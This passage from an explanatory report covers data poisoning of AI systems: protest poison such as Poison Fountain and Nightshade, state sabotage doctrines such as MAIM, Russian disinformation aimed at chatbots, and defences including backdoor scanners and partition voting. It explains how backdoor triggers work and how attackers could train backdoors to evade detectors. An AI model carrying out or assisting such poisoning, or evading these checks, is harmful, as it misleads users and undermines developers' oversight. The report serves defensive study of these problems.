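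Intent to take customers from a rival can't distinguish manipulation from fair competition, since truthful comparisons in advertisements have the same purpose. Whether the content is favorable doesn't matter much either, since the reviews that got Plansky suspended gave his scope five stars.

Even when a practice is clearly wrong, several companies may share the blame. According to 北京青年报, the brand can blame its GEO provider, the provider can say it only optimised content, and the AI platform can say it only collected what was on the web. 陈 and 朱 would usually hold the brand mainly responsible if it ordered the false claims or knowingly allowed them. They would also hold the provider liable if it invented the data or knowingly helped. They don't think an AI company should be liable for every false page its chatbot cites, but they would require it to act once it learned of illegal content.

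## Why do protesters and states try to damage AI models?

Some opponents of AI want to make models unreliable so that people stop trusting them. Some lawyers and strategists discuss whether governments should damage a rival country's AI, because they fear what it could do in a war. Neither group is trying to win customers, so they may count an attack as a success even if it makes a model worse for everyone. By contrast, a company that gets a chatbot to recommend its kettle wants people to keep trusting the chatbot.

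### Faulty code for crawlers

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is a web service that generates faulty code and text. Website owners can set their servers to recognise AI companies' crawlers and send them this material. In a statement quoted in Landymore (2026), *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project's makers call machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project worked for major US AI companies. The member argued that nobody could stop a technology that had already spread worldwide, so only weapons were left.

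atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, includes a sample of the poison. The code is meant to calculate how large the Earth looks from a satellite, but it gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 kilometres, about 1,000 too many, and subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it. Someone skimming the code could miss both errors. But the second makes the program try to calculate an angle whose sine is greater than 1. No such angle exists, so the program would stop with an error message. A developer who runs code before training a model on it would discard this sample, but might keep one whose results are only slightly wrong.

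In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, checked 322 by hand and found a defect in 68% of those, usually broken logic. They also ran the responses through public versions of the filters that developers use to clean training data. The filter for code let through 93.6% of the poison, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Three filters for text let through 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1%. Most of the rejected text broke a rule that most words must contain a letter, but real technical documentation breaks that rule even more often. None of the filters rejected text because it was false.

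The poison also has to end up in the data that a developer collects. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, all from the project's own site. Zhang and colleagues also searched the archive for one independent website that served the poison, but didn't find it. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so they may have taken in more.

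Poison Fountain was inspired by research in which a small amount of malicious data had a large effect, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. A Hacker News commenter contrasted the project with the 250-document study, whose poison always paired one trigger with gibberish. Poison Fountain's errors are all different and have no trigger, so correct code on the same subjects counteracts them. A single monthly crawl also contains roughly two billion pages.

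Other protesters try to waste a crawler's time with tarpits, programs such as Nepenthes and Iocaine that lead it into an endless maze of generated pages. When Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler into their own copy of Iocaine and stopped it after 1,500 requests, it had 5,053 addresses left to visit. The nonsense on these pages can end up in training data, but rarely does. The researchers searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze.

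### A president dead of rabies

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post false news stories for AI systems to repeat. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In one of its stories, US Vice President JD Vance, "aged 205", had rabies and bit President Trump, who believed the bite would give him superpowers. In June, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed AI summaries in which Trump had died of rabies on the 7th of that month. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes the error partly to the group and partly to the AI combining its sources badly.

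DuckDuckGo rents its models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the group almost certainly didn't change them. DuckDuckGo has apparently corrected the answer since. The group used the same method as commercial GEO. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether to call it poisoning or a brand campaign depends on one's perspective.

Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts "clearly satire". That description fits the original post, but DuckDuckGo's summary mentioned the death without the jokes.

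### How Nightshade changes what a picture teaches

Direct poisoning of text and code is a small part of the protest. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 posts about concrete actions against AI in 25 Reddit communities, and only 151 were about this kind of data poisoning. In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, people more often discussed tools that alter pictures, above all Nightshade and Glaze. Glaze is meant to stop models from imitating an artist's style, and Nightshade to damage models that train on the altered pictures. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024.

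Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago described the method in *Nightshade* (2023). Suppose an artist wants to corrupt what a model learns about dogs. The program takes a picture of a dog, $x$, and a picture of a cat, $a$, which it has generated with an image model. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the dog picture:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(a)\rVert \quad\text{such that the visible change stays below a set limit}$$

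Here $F$ is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. After the change, people still see a dog, but the numbers resemble those for a picture of a cat. The caption is still "dog", which is correct, so a person checking the dataset would find nothing wrong. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

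Like other targeted poisoning, the attack needs little material because most subjects are rare in training data. In one large set, more than 92% of subjects each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the pictures. Nightshade also makes all its pictures change the model in the same way. After training on 50 poisoned pictures, a version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model, drew deformed dogs, and after 300 its dogs looked like cats. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a subject in SDXL, a larger model.

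The damage spread to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf". When the researchers attacked a few hundred subjects at once, the model also drew other things badly. However, they mostly gave existing models further training on a much smaller dataset than the original. Corrupting a common subject in a model trained from scratch on billions of pictures would take far more poison.

### Later tests of Nightshade

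Developers can filter out the altered pictures. In *LightShed*, Foerster and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise the patterns that Nightshade adds. It detected poisoned pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could remove most of the alteration. Training it required many altered pictures, which anyone can make with the free program. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which enlarging a picture was enough to weaken similar protections.

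Artists also can't be sure that poisoned pictures will work on new models. Shan and colleagues found that poison made with one model also worked on others, but all the models they tested dated from 2023 or earlier. Developers can keep changing their models and filters, but an artist can't update copies of a picture that other people have already made. Some Reddit users already say that new models learn from altered pictures without trouble. Zhang and colleagues counted 14 posts reporting a removal tool, code for one, or a training test in which the alteration failed. These reports are anecdotes, and outsiders can't properly test the alterations on the latest commercial models because they can't train them.

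Nightshade could serve its makers' purpose without ruining a model. They say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that developers would rather pay artists. Even a filter that caught every poisoned picture would cost something to run. But if it cost a fraction of a cent per picture, the added expense would be too small to persuade developers to buy licences.

### Has any of this made a model worse?

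Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain, Nightshade or the Reddit groups made a model in commercial use less capable. The DuckDuckGo error is well documented, but it temporarily affected a search summary and did not change the models. Zhang and colleagues collected poison but trained no models on it, so their study can't show its effects.

Outsiders might not notice a small effect. A participant in the Hacker News discussion pointed out in January 2026 that models have improved while the campaigns have been running, but they might have improved slightly faster on cleaner data. A developer could check by retraining a model without the suspect pages, but if the poison had worked, it would have little reason to publish the result, since doing so would encourage more poisoning.

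### Who gets hurt?

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If faulty code made a model worse, its users would suffer first, and some of them may dislike AI as much as the protesters do. A participant in the Hacker News discussion asked what would happen if someone took a chatbot's medical advice and died. Small developers might also suffer more than the companies the protesters dislike most, since large companies have departments for cleaning data. Another participant wondered whether poisoning would only strengthen the existing oligopoly.

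Defenders of poisoning reply that people shouldn't trust these systems with life-and-death decisions anyway. One defender welcomed the loss of trust, and another argued that each delay gains time for more effective action against AI. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) places data poisoning in a tradition of civil disobedience and workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. That example also supports the critics, because the salt ended up in the guests' coffee.

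Artists have a stronger reply. Thomson, a media researcher, describes poisoning as an answer to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users". A developer can avoid Nightshade by leaving an artist's pictures alone or asking permission. Poison Fountain offers AI companies no similar way to avoid it, since its stated aim is to damage machine intelligence in general. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can manipulate models but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. That doubt seems right for the rabies story, which caused DuckDuckGo some embarrassment but did not benefit artists.

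### Poisoning an enemy's military AI

A state at war has a more direct reason to make an enemy's AI fail. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for covert poisoning in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point. In his example, enemy drones trained on poisoned data misidentify American equipment. He expects the best results from an engineer on the enemy's system who secretly cooperates with the United States, though this is also the riskiest method. Attackers could also introduce small distortions gradually, or plant a backdoor.

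Conti argues that Title 50, the part of US law that governs covert action, would allow poisoning in peacetime, before the enemy's system reaches the battlefield. Title 50 covers secret attempts to influence military conditions abroad and requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. The law of armed conflict wouldn't strictly apply in peacetime, but Conti wants planners to follow its principles anyway: attack only military systems, expect a concrete advantage, and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

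The last of these principles could be difficult to follow. A drone that can't recognise an American tank may also mistake a bus for one. Conti therefore recommends triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He also warns that the enemy may keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if it kills civilians.

Retaliation is a further risk. Conti considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its military and related users rely on open, commercial or foreign datasets. An enemy could use the same methods to make American systems misidentify friendly troops or give essential supplies a low priority. He proposes developing attacks and defences together, but doesn't show that the United States would gain more from such a contest than it would lose.

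In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine the international law on poisoning the data China uses for AI research. They conclude that China's research is not an armed attack, so the United States can't claim self-defence. But they think poisoning would rarely count as a use of force, so it usually wouldn't need that justification. They find no rule of international law that forbids sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage.

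States must also not coerce one another in matters that each is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that whether an operation breaks this rule depends more on its intended result than on the corruption of data. An operation meant to dictate China's policy might be illegal, while a narrower one that only slowed a project might be legal. They want each case judged separately, partly because states have so far done little that could clarify the rule. They say they are not advocating such operations.

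### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang extended the idea of sabotage to a rival's most advanced civilian AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate every other state, and that losing control of it would endanger everyone. Either danger gives rivals a reason to sabotage a project to build superintelligence, and knowing this should deter a state from starting one.

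The attacks form a ladder, from spying to war:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing the model's parameters |
| Open sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
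| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

An insider could degrade a training run by altering the data or the model's parameters, or hackers could interfere with the training calculations. The developer would then spend months and a great deal of money on a mediocre model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. They note that training results are hard to predict even without an attack, so a developer may blame the failure on bad luck. The ByteDance case suggests that this is realistic, because the company's engineers blamed faulty machines for months.

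The proposal asks states to preserve this vulnerability by agreeing to build data centres far from cities and not in bunkers. They would also allow inspections so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot.

### Can rivals see what they are supposed to stop?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that states could tell when to attack. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less computing power than American models, surprised US policymakers in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Spying could also raise tensions, because a state that watches a rival's research can steal it.

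A state trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence might often attack the wrong project. Suppose the rival has 20 large AI projects, one of which is an attempt at superintelligence. Intelligence services recognise the dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly suspect each harmless one 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. If they demanded stronger evidence, they would raise fewer false alarms but be more likely to miss the dangerous project.

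Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps and no single step obviously justifies an attack. They also doubt that sabotage would work well enough, because developers can rebuild data centres or continue training elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may not be credible either, since in 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

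Researchers at the think tank RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, summarise. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is also what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope. Suppose a successful project is worth $V$, sabotage succeeds with probability $p$, and being sabotaged costs an extra $C$ beyond the loss of the project. The threat deters the state only if

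$$pC > (1-p)V$$

If $C$ is zero, the threat fails unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If $p$ is 90%, the threat works only if $C$ is more than a ninth of $V$, and $V$ could be enormous because it is the value of superintelligence to the state that controls it.

### The authors' answer

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which requires a state to know who attacked it and keep enough weapons to strike back. Under MAIM, the saboteur can remain unknown because the strategy depends on stopping a project before it succeeds.

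They also propose drawing a clear line at AI systems that carry out AI research entirely on their own. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which leaves time to intervene. Other lines can stay vague. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. They argue that sabotage would be effective because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

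MAIM's defenders reply to the RAND objection that a determined state would still have to pay for defences and would face increasingly severe attacks, which would raise $C$ in the inequality above. They attribute the risk of mistaken attacks to the race for superintelligence, which would exist without MAIM. This is a fair point about spying and suspicion, but a doctrine that encourages states to prepare sabotage could also make them quicker to use it.

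Secretly degrading training runs suits this plan less well than attacking openly. A developer who mistakes sabotage for bad luck will try again, so the attack delays the project without deterring anyone. To send a warning, the attacker must reveal that the failure was deliberate, and so loses much of the protection of secrecy. The paper's claim that deterrence works without attribution holds only if the victim at least suspects sabotage.

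### Russian claims in chatbots' answers

Some campaigns, such as the Pravda network, need AI models to work well. The network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. Some of the sites have only about a thousand human visitors a month, so the group suspects that the articles are meant for AI systems. If so, the operators want chatbots that repeat Russian claims but still make enough sense for people to trust them.

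Audits disagree widely about how well this works:

| Audit | Chatbots | Answers repeating false claims | Answers citing the sources studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 33% | 12% (Pravda network) |
| Alyukov and colleagues, August 2025 | 4 | 5% | 8% (Pravda network) |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, October 2025 | 4 | not measured | 18% (all Russian state-attributed sources) |

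Much of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, chose 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question from a user who openly wanted to produce disinformation. If chatbots repeated the claims in 10%, 30% and 60% of these cases (invented figures), the average would be 33%, but someone asking a neutral question would get a false answer only 10% of the time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a pattern like this, with chatbots citing Russian sources in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

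NewsGuard didn't publish its questions, so others can't repeat the test exactly. It also sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Alyukov and colleagues are academics, but they tested fewer chatbots with a small set of questions, and a different set could have changed their result too.

The audits also measured different things. NewsGuard's 33% doesn't show that the Pravda network caused the answers, because a chatbot can repeat a claim that it found in Russian state media or on social networks. A chatbot can also cite a Pravda site to rebut it, as most of the citations in Alyukov and colleagues' audit did. The two audits' figures for citations of the network are much closer, at 12% for NewsGuard and 8% for Alyukov and colleagues.

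Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots mostly cited the network on narrow subjects that few reliable outlets had covered. They therefore blame gaps in the available information more than deliberate manipulation of AI. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist who publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps, intentionally or not.

Citations suggest that a chatbot found a page through web search, and they are little evidence of whether the network has influenced models through training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning removed most of the effect of planted brand claims. It removed all of the effect in their largest model when the planted text, like an ordinary article, had no labels marking it as a conversation. But they warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web in languages with little online text. The audits' overall rates could hide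 an effect in those languages if most of the questions are in widely spoken ones.

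## How can a developer detect sabotage and limit its effect?

Ordinary tests reveal an attack that makes a model worse at everything. They can miss an attack on a single subject, and they almost always miss a backdoor. The checks a developer should run therefore depend on the attacker's goal.

### General damage

A developer can detect general damage by testing each new version of a model on examples kept out of training. These examples should come from a source the attacker can't reach. If the developer instead sets aside a random tenth of a poisoned collection, about a tenth of the poison ends up in the test set, and the model scores higher for repeating it.

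The test set also has to be large. Chance alone can move the measured accuracy of a 95% accurate model by about 1.4 percentage points either way with 1,000 test examples, and by about 0.4 points with 10,000. Sabotage that lowers accuracy by half a point would be undetectable with the smaller test set and barely detectable with the larger one.

Even a clear drop in accuracy doesn't prove sabotage, because careless labelling or a faulty crawler can have the same effect. Either way, the developer can look for the cause by retraining without one data source at a time and seeing which omission makes the drop disappear. This requires a record of the data's provenance, meaning where each item came from and when.

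Nelson and colleagues, who attacked SpamBayes, also proposed a finer version of this search. As NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* describes it, the developer checks how each example affects accuracy and leaves out any that lowers it. Checking every example is practical for a small spam filter but not for billions of web pages. It also doesn't stop a backdoor, because a poisoned example that leaves accuracy unchanged passes the check.

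The quickest repair is to go back to an earlier version. A company that retrains its spam filter every week can reinstall last week's filter and lose only a few days of learning. This works less well against slow poisoning, such as the junk traffic that grew by 1% or 2% a week, because no version is clearly the last good one. If poison is spread evenly through a language model's training data, nearly every saved version was trained on some of it.

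### Damage to one subject

In the vaccine study from NYU Langone, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the poisoned models matched clean ones even on benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical models. Only questions about the poisoned subject would have revealed the damage.

A developer can't test every subject thoroughly, but it can concentrate on those an attacker has a reason to choose, such as vaccines, elections or competing products. If it asks 100 questions on each of 1,000 subjects and the model normally answers 95% correctly, two or three dozen undamaged subjects will score at least five points below normal by chance alone. The developer would therefore have to retest any low-scoring subject with new questions before looking for poison.

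Deduplication, or removing repeated text, limits the effect of an attacker posting the same article on hundreds of sites. It's less useful if the attacker has a language model reword every copy. Provenance records may still help, for example by showing that most of the praise for a new kettle comes from a few websites that all appeared in the same month.

A developer can also check the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Alber and colleagues did this with medical answers and caught 91.9% of harmful content. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 81.3% of the answers flagged were harmful, so nearly one alarm in five was false. The method works whether a false claim came from an attacker or an honest mistake, but it needs a body of agreed facts, which doesn't exist for questions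 such as which kettle is best.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cites a proof that there are limits to what any defence can achieve when an attack targets a whole group of inputs. It suggests controlling who can change the data, checking where the data came from, and training with differential privacy, which may lower accuracy.

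### Backdoors

Deduplication would probably not have stopped the gibberish backdoor in the 250-document study, because the poisoned documents had little in common except the trigger. A junk filter is more likely to catch gibberish, but it won't catch poisoned documents that read like normal text.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean maths exercises for fine-tuning. The poison was meant to help an attacker extract proprietary data from the trained model. The researchers tried to find it with three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the 100, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary exercises. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report poison that survived all 11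 defences they applied to the data. They recommend combining provenance records with audits of the finished model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents one such audit, a scanner. It first gives the model little more than the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. A backdoored model often continues with fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, because it has memorised them especially well. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one as a possible trigger.

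The scanner can recognise a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt and produces much less random output. A request for a poem about joy normally has many plausible answers, but when the prompt contains the trigger, only the attacker's answer is likely. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

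AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed text, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models that write insecure code when triggered, an output that can take many forms.

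The scanner needs the model's parameters, so customers who only rent access to a model can't use it. It may also miss triggers that aren't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor.

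Not all backdoors respond to an approximate trigger, either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoor that switched a model to German hardly reacted to triggers that only resembled the real one. An attacker could train a backdoor to be this precise to make the scanner's search harder.

A developer can also monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is activating. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple detectors that use a model's internal values to predict when it will misbehave, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. Given one triggered and one normal prompt, the detectors rated the triggered one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. But researchers had built these backdoored models for study, and an attacker who knew about such a detector could train a backdoor to avoid it.

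### Merging updates from participants who may be dishonest

In federated learning, the server can check only the updates. Suppose seven hospitals train a model together, and their honest updates for one parameter would be 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The table shows what happens when the hospitals with the highest values send different updates instead.

| What the server receives | Mean | Median |
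|---|---|---|
| Seven honest updates | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One hospital sends −1,000 | −142 | 0.9 |
| Three hospitals send −1,000 | −428 | 0.7 |
| Three hospitals send 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| Four hospitals send −1,000 | −571 | −1,000 |

A single hospital can move the mean of the updates as far as it likes. The median is the middle value, so sending −1,000,000 would do no more harm than sending −1,000. The median stays within the range of the honest updates as long as dishonest hospitals are a minority, but a dishonest majority can set it to any value.

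Subtle updates can still do harm. Three hospitals that send 0.6 shift the median as far as three that send −1,000, but 0.6 would not look suspicious. In both cases, the parameter moves 30% less than it should. Such shifts add up over many rounds, as they did in the attacks by Fang and colleagues.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* likewise concludes that determined attackers can design harmful updates that merging rules accept. Limiting the size of updates and adding random noise can help, but they usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and neither stops every attack.

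Robust merging can also be unfair to honest participants. If the hospital that sent 1.3 treated only children and honestly sent 3.0 instead, the median would still be 1.0. The model might then work poorly for those children, because the rule can't distinguish unusual patients from sabotage. Charging for unusual updates, as Dorner and colleagues proposed for competing firms, has a similar drawback.

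### Voting by models trained on separate data

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into slices, train a separate model on each and let the models vote on every answer. A fixed formula assigns each example to a slice based only on the example's content. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote on each answer.

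Suppose there are 1,000 slices, and 700 models label an email "ham" while 300 label it "spam". Each vote that the attacker turns reduces the lead of 400 by two. After 199 turned votes, the result is still 501 to 499, and after 200 it is a tie. In general, the answer can't change as long as the number of examples added or removed is below

$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the first and second most popular answers. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two slices, so the email's label is safe against fewer than 100 altered examples. The guarantee holds even if a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a model. It doesn't mean the answer is right, only that this much poisoning can't change it.

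The defence lowers accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for 60,000 handwritten digits and the 50,000 colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of images an attacker can add or remove while the method still guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Images | Slices | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
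|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The method works well for digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. With 1,000 slices of photographs, each model learns ten categories from about 50 pictures, and the vote is wrong more often than right. An ordinary network trained on all the photographs can reach about 95% accuracy. Even with 50 slices, the guarantee covers only nine images, or 0.018% of the data, whereas the attacks by Lu and colleagues used 3%.

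If the attacker can change only the labels, each model can learn from all the photographs without their labels and use labels only from its own slice. With 1,000 slices, this version reached 89.0% accuracy and withstood 392 changed labels.

Training 1,000 small models took about five hours on one graphics processor, since each learned from so little data. The larger computing burden comes later, because every new picture has to go through all 1,000 models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) shows that far fewer slices of training data can give stronger guarantees against changed labels if the developer also calculates how much poison each model can withstand. These calculations apply to very wide neural networks.

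A much better guarantee against every kind of poisoning may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the amount of poison any defence can tolerate depends on how many clean examples a learner needs to get an answer right. If this is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence, provided each model learns as much as possible from its slice of the data.

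### Why large language models don't vote

If a developer divided 10 trillion tokens into 1,000 slices, each model would train on 10 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used in the 250-document study, that is enough for a model with 500 million parameters. Combining a thousand models of this size can't produce a reasoned answer that none of them could produce alone.

Voting on text is also harder than voting on labels. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a change to one token affects all the tokens after it. If the models vote on whole answers instead, they will rarely produce exactly the same text, so the votes are split among many different answers.

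Ghitu and Wicker adapted the method to fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller. They divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools into 500 slices, fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

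However, one graphics processor running the 500 models in turn took 150 seconds to produce an answer, instead of 0.3. A company could avoid the delay by running them in parallel on many processors, but that would be expensive. The guarantee also doesn't cover poison from pre-training, because all 500 copies started from the same model. Ghitu and Wicker describe backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

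Voting can help even where its guarantee doesn't apply. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data that teaches a model people's preferences, enough to reach all 20 slices. The attack aimed to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against the vote.

### Removing poison after training

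A developer who finds poison can delete it and retrain the model. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that this fails if some of the poison remains in the data. If an attacker planted 500 gibberish documents and the developer found only half, the other 250 could be enough to recreate the backdoor.

Retraining a large model is also expensive, so researchers are developing unlearning methods, which remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Schoepf and Foster's method works on image models even if the developer has identified only some of the poisoned examples. It lowered accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

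Unlearning isn't reliable even when the developer knows exactly which examples are bad. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image model that had learned from photographs with wrong labels. One method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 photographs but not when removing 5,000. Results also varied greatly with the type of attack.

Finding poisoned examples in a large dataset may be impractical, according to *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which studies models that summarise documents. It proposes testing the finished model instead, by slightly rewording the first sentences of a document. This made the poisoned models' summaries much worse because those models relied too much on the opening, whereas clean models take the whole document into account.

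A developer that can't find the poison can try to train the bad behaviour away. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that further training on trusted data often works well but doesn't always protect a model. In the 250-document study, at least 1,700 more steps of ordinary pre-training weakened the German backdoor only slowly, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. Microsoft cites research by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

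A newer approach is to add a second backdoor deliberately. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender trains the model on a trigger of its own so that the two backdoors merge, then breaks the merged backdoor with further training. One test used a model with 7 billion parameters and the trigger "As my personal assistant". The defence cut the attack's success rate from 83.5% to zero when the attacker wanted toxic answers, and from 89.4% to 1.4% when the attacker wanted refusals. These results are much better than ordinary training usually gives, but they come from a small model with a backdoor the researchers planted themselves.

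### Who did it, and was it deliberate?

A developer can rarely tell from poisoned data why someone created it, and even a backdoor can arise by accident. Suppose a clinic photographs moles next to a ruler only when a doctor suspects cancer. A model trained on these pictures may learn to diagnose cancer whenever a ruler appears, just as if an attacker had chosen the ruler as a trigger.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data. The researchers could find and remove poisoned examples only by assuming that the backdoor was the strongest pattern in the data. An attacker might evade this defense by planting a weaker backdoor.

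Poison forensics traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. This can identify a document or a contributor's account, but not the person behind it or their motive. In the cases where investigators identified someone, the evidence came from outside the training data. ByteDance's engineers relied on login records, whereas the antivirus firms had only anonymous uploads and never found the sender.

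A developer can delete a bad source without knowing the motive, but it needs evidence of who was responsible before it sues a competitor or excludes a partner from joint training. Someone could frame a rival by submitting poisoned data in the rival's name, as sellers on Amazon and Taobao framed competitors with fake reviews and orders.

### What the law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be resilient against attacks. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and of pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning.

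These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

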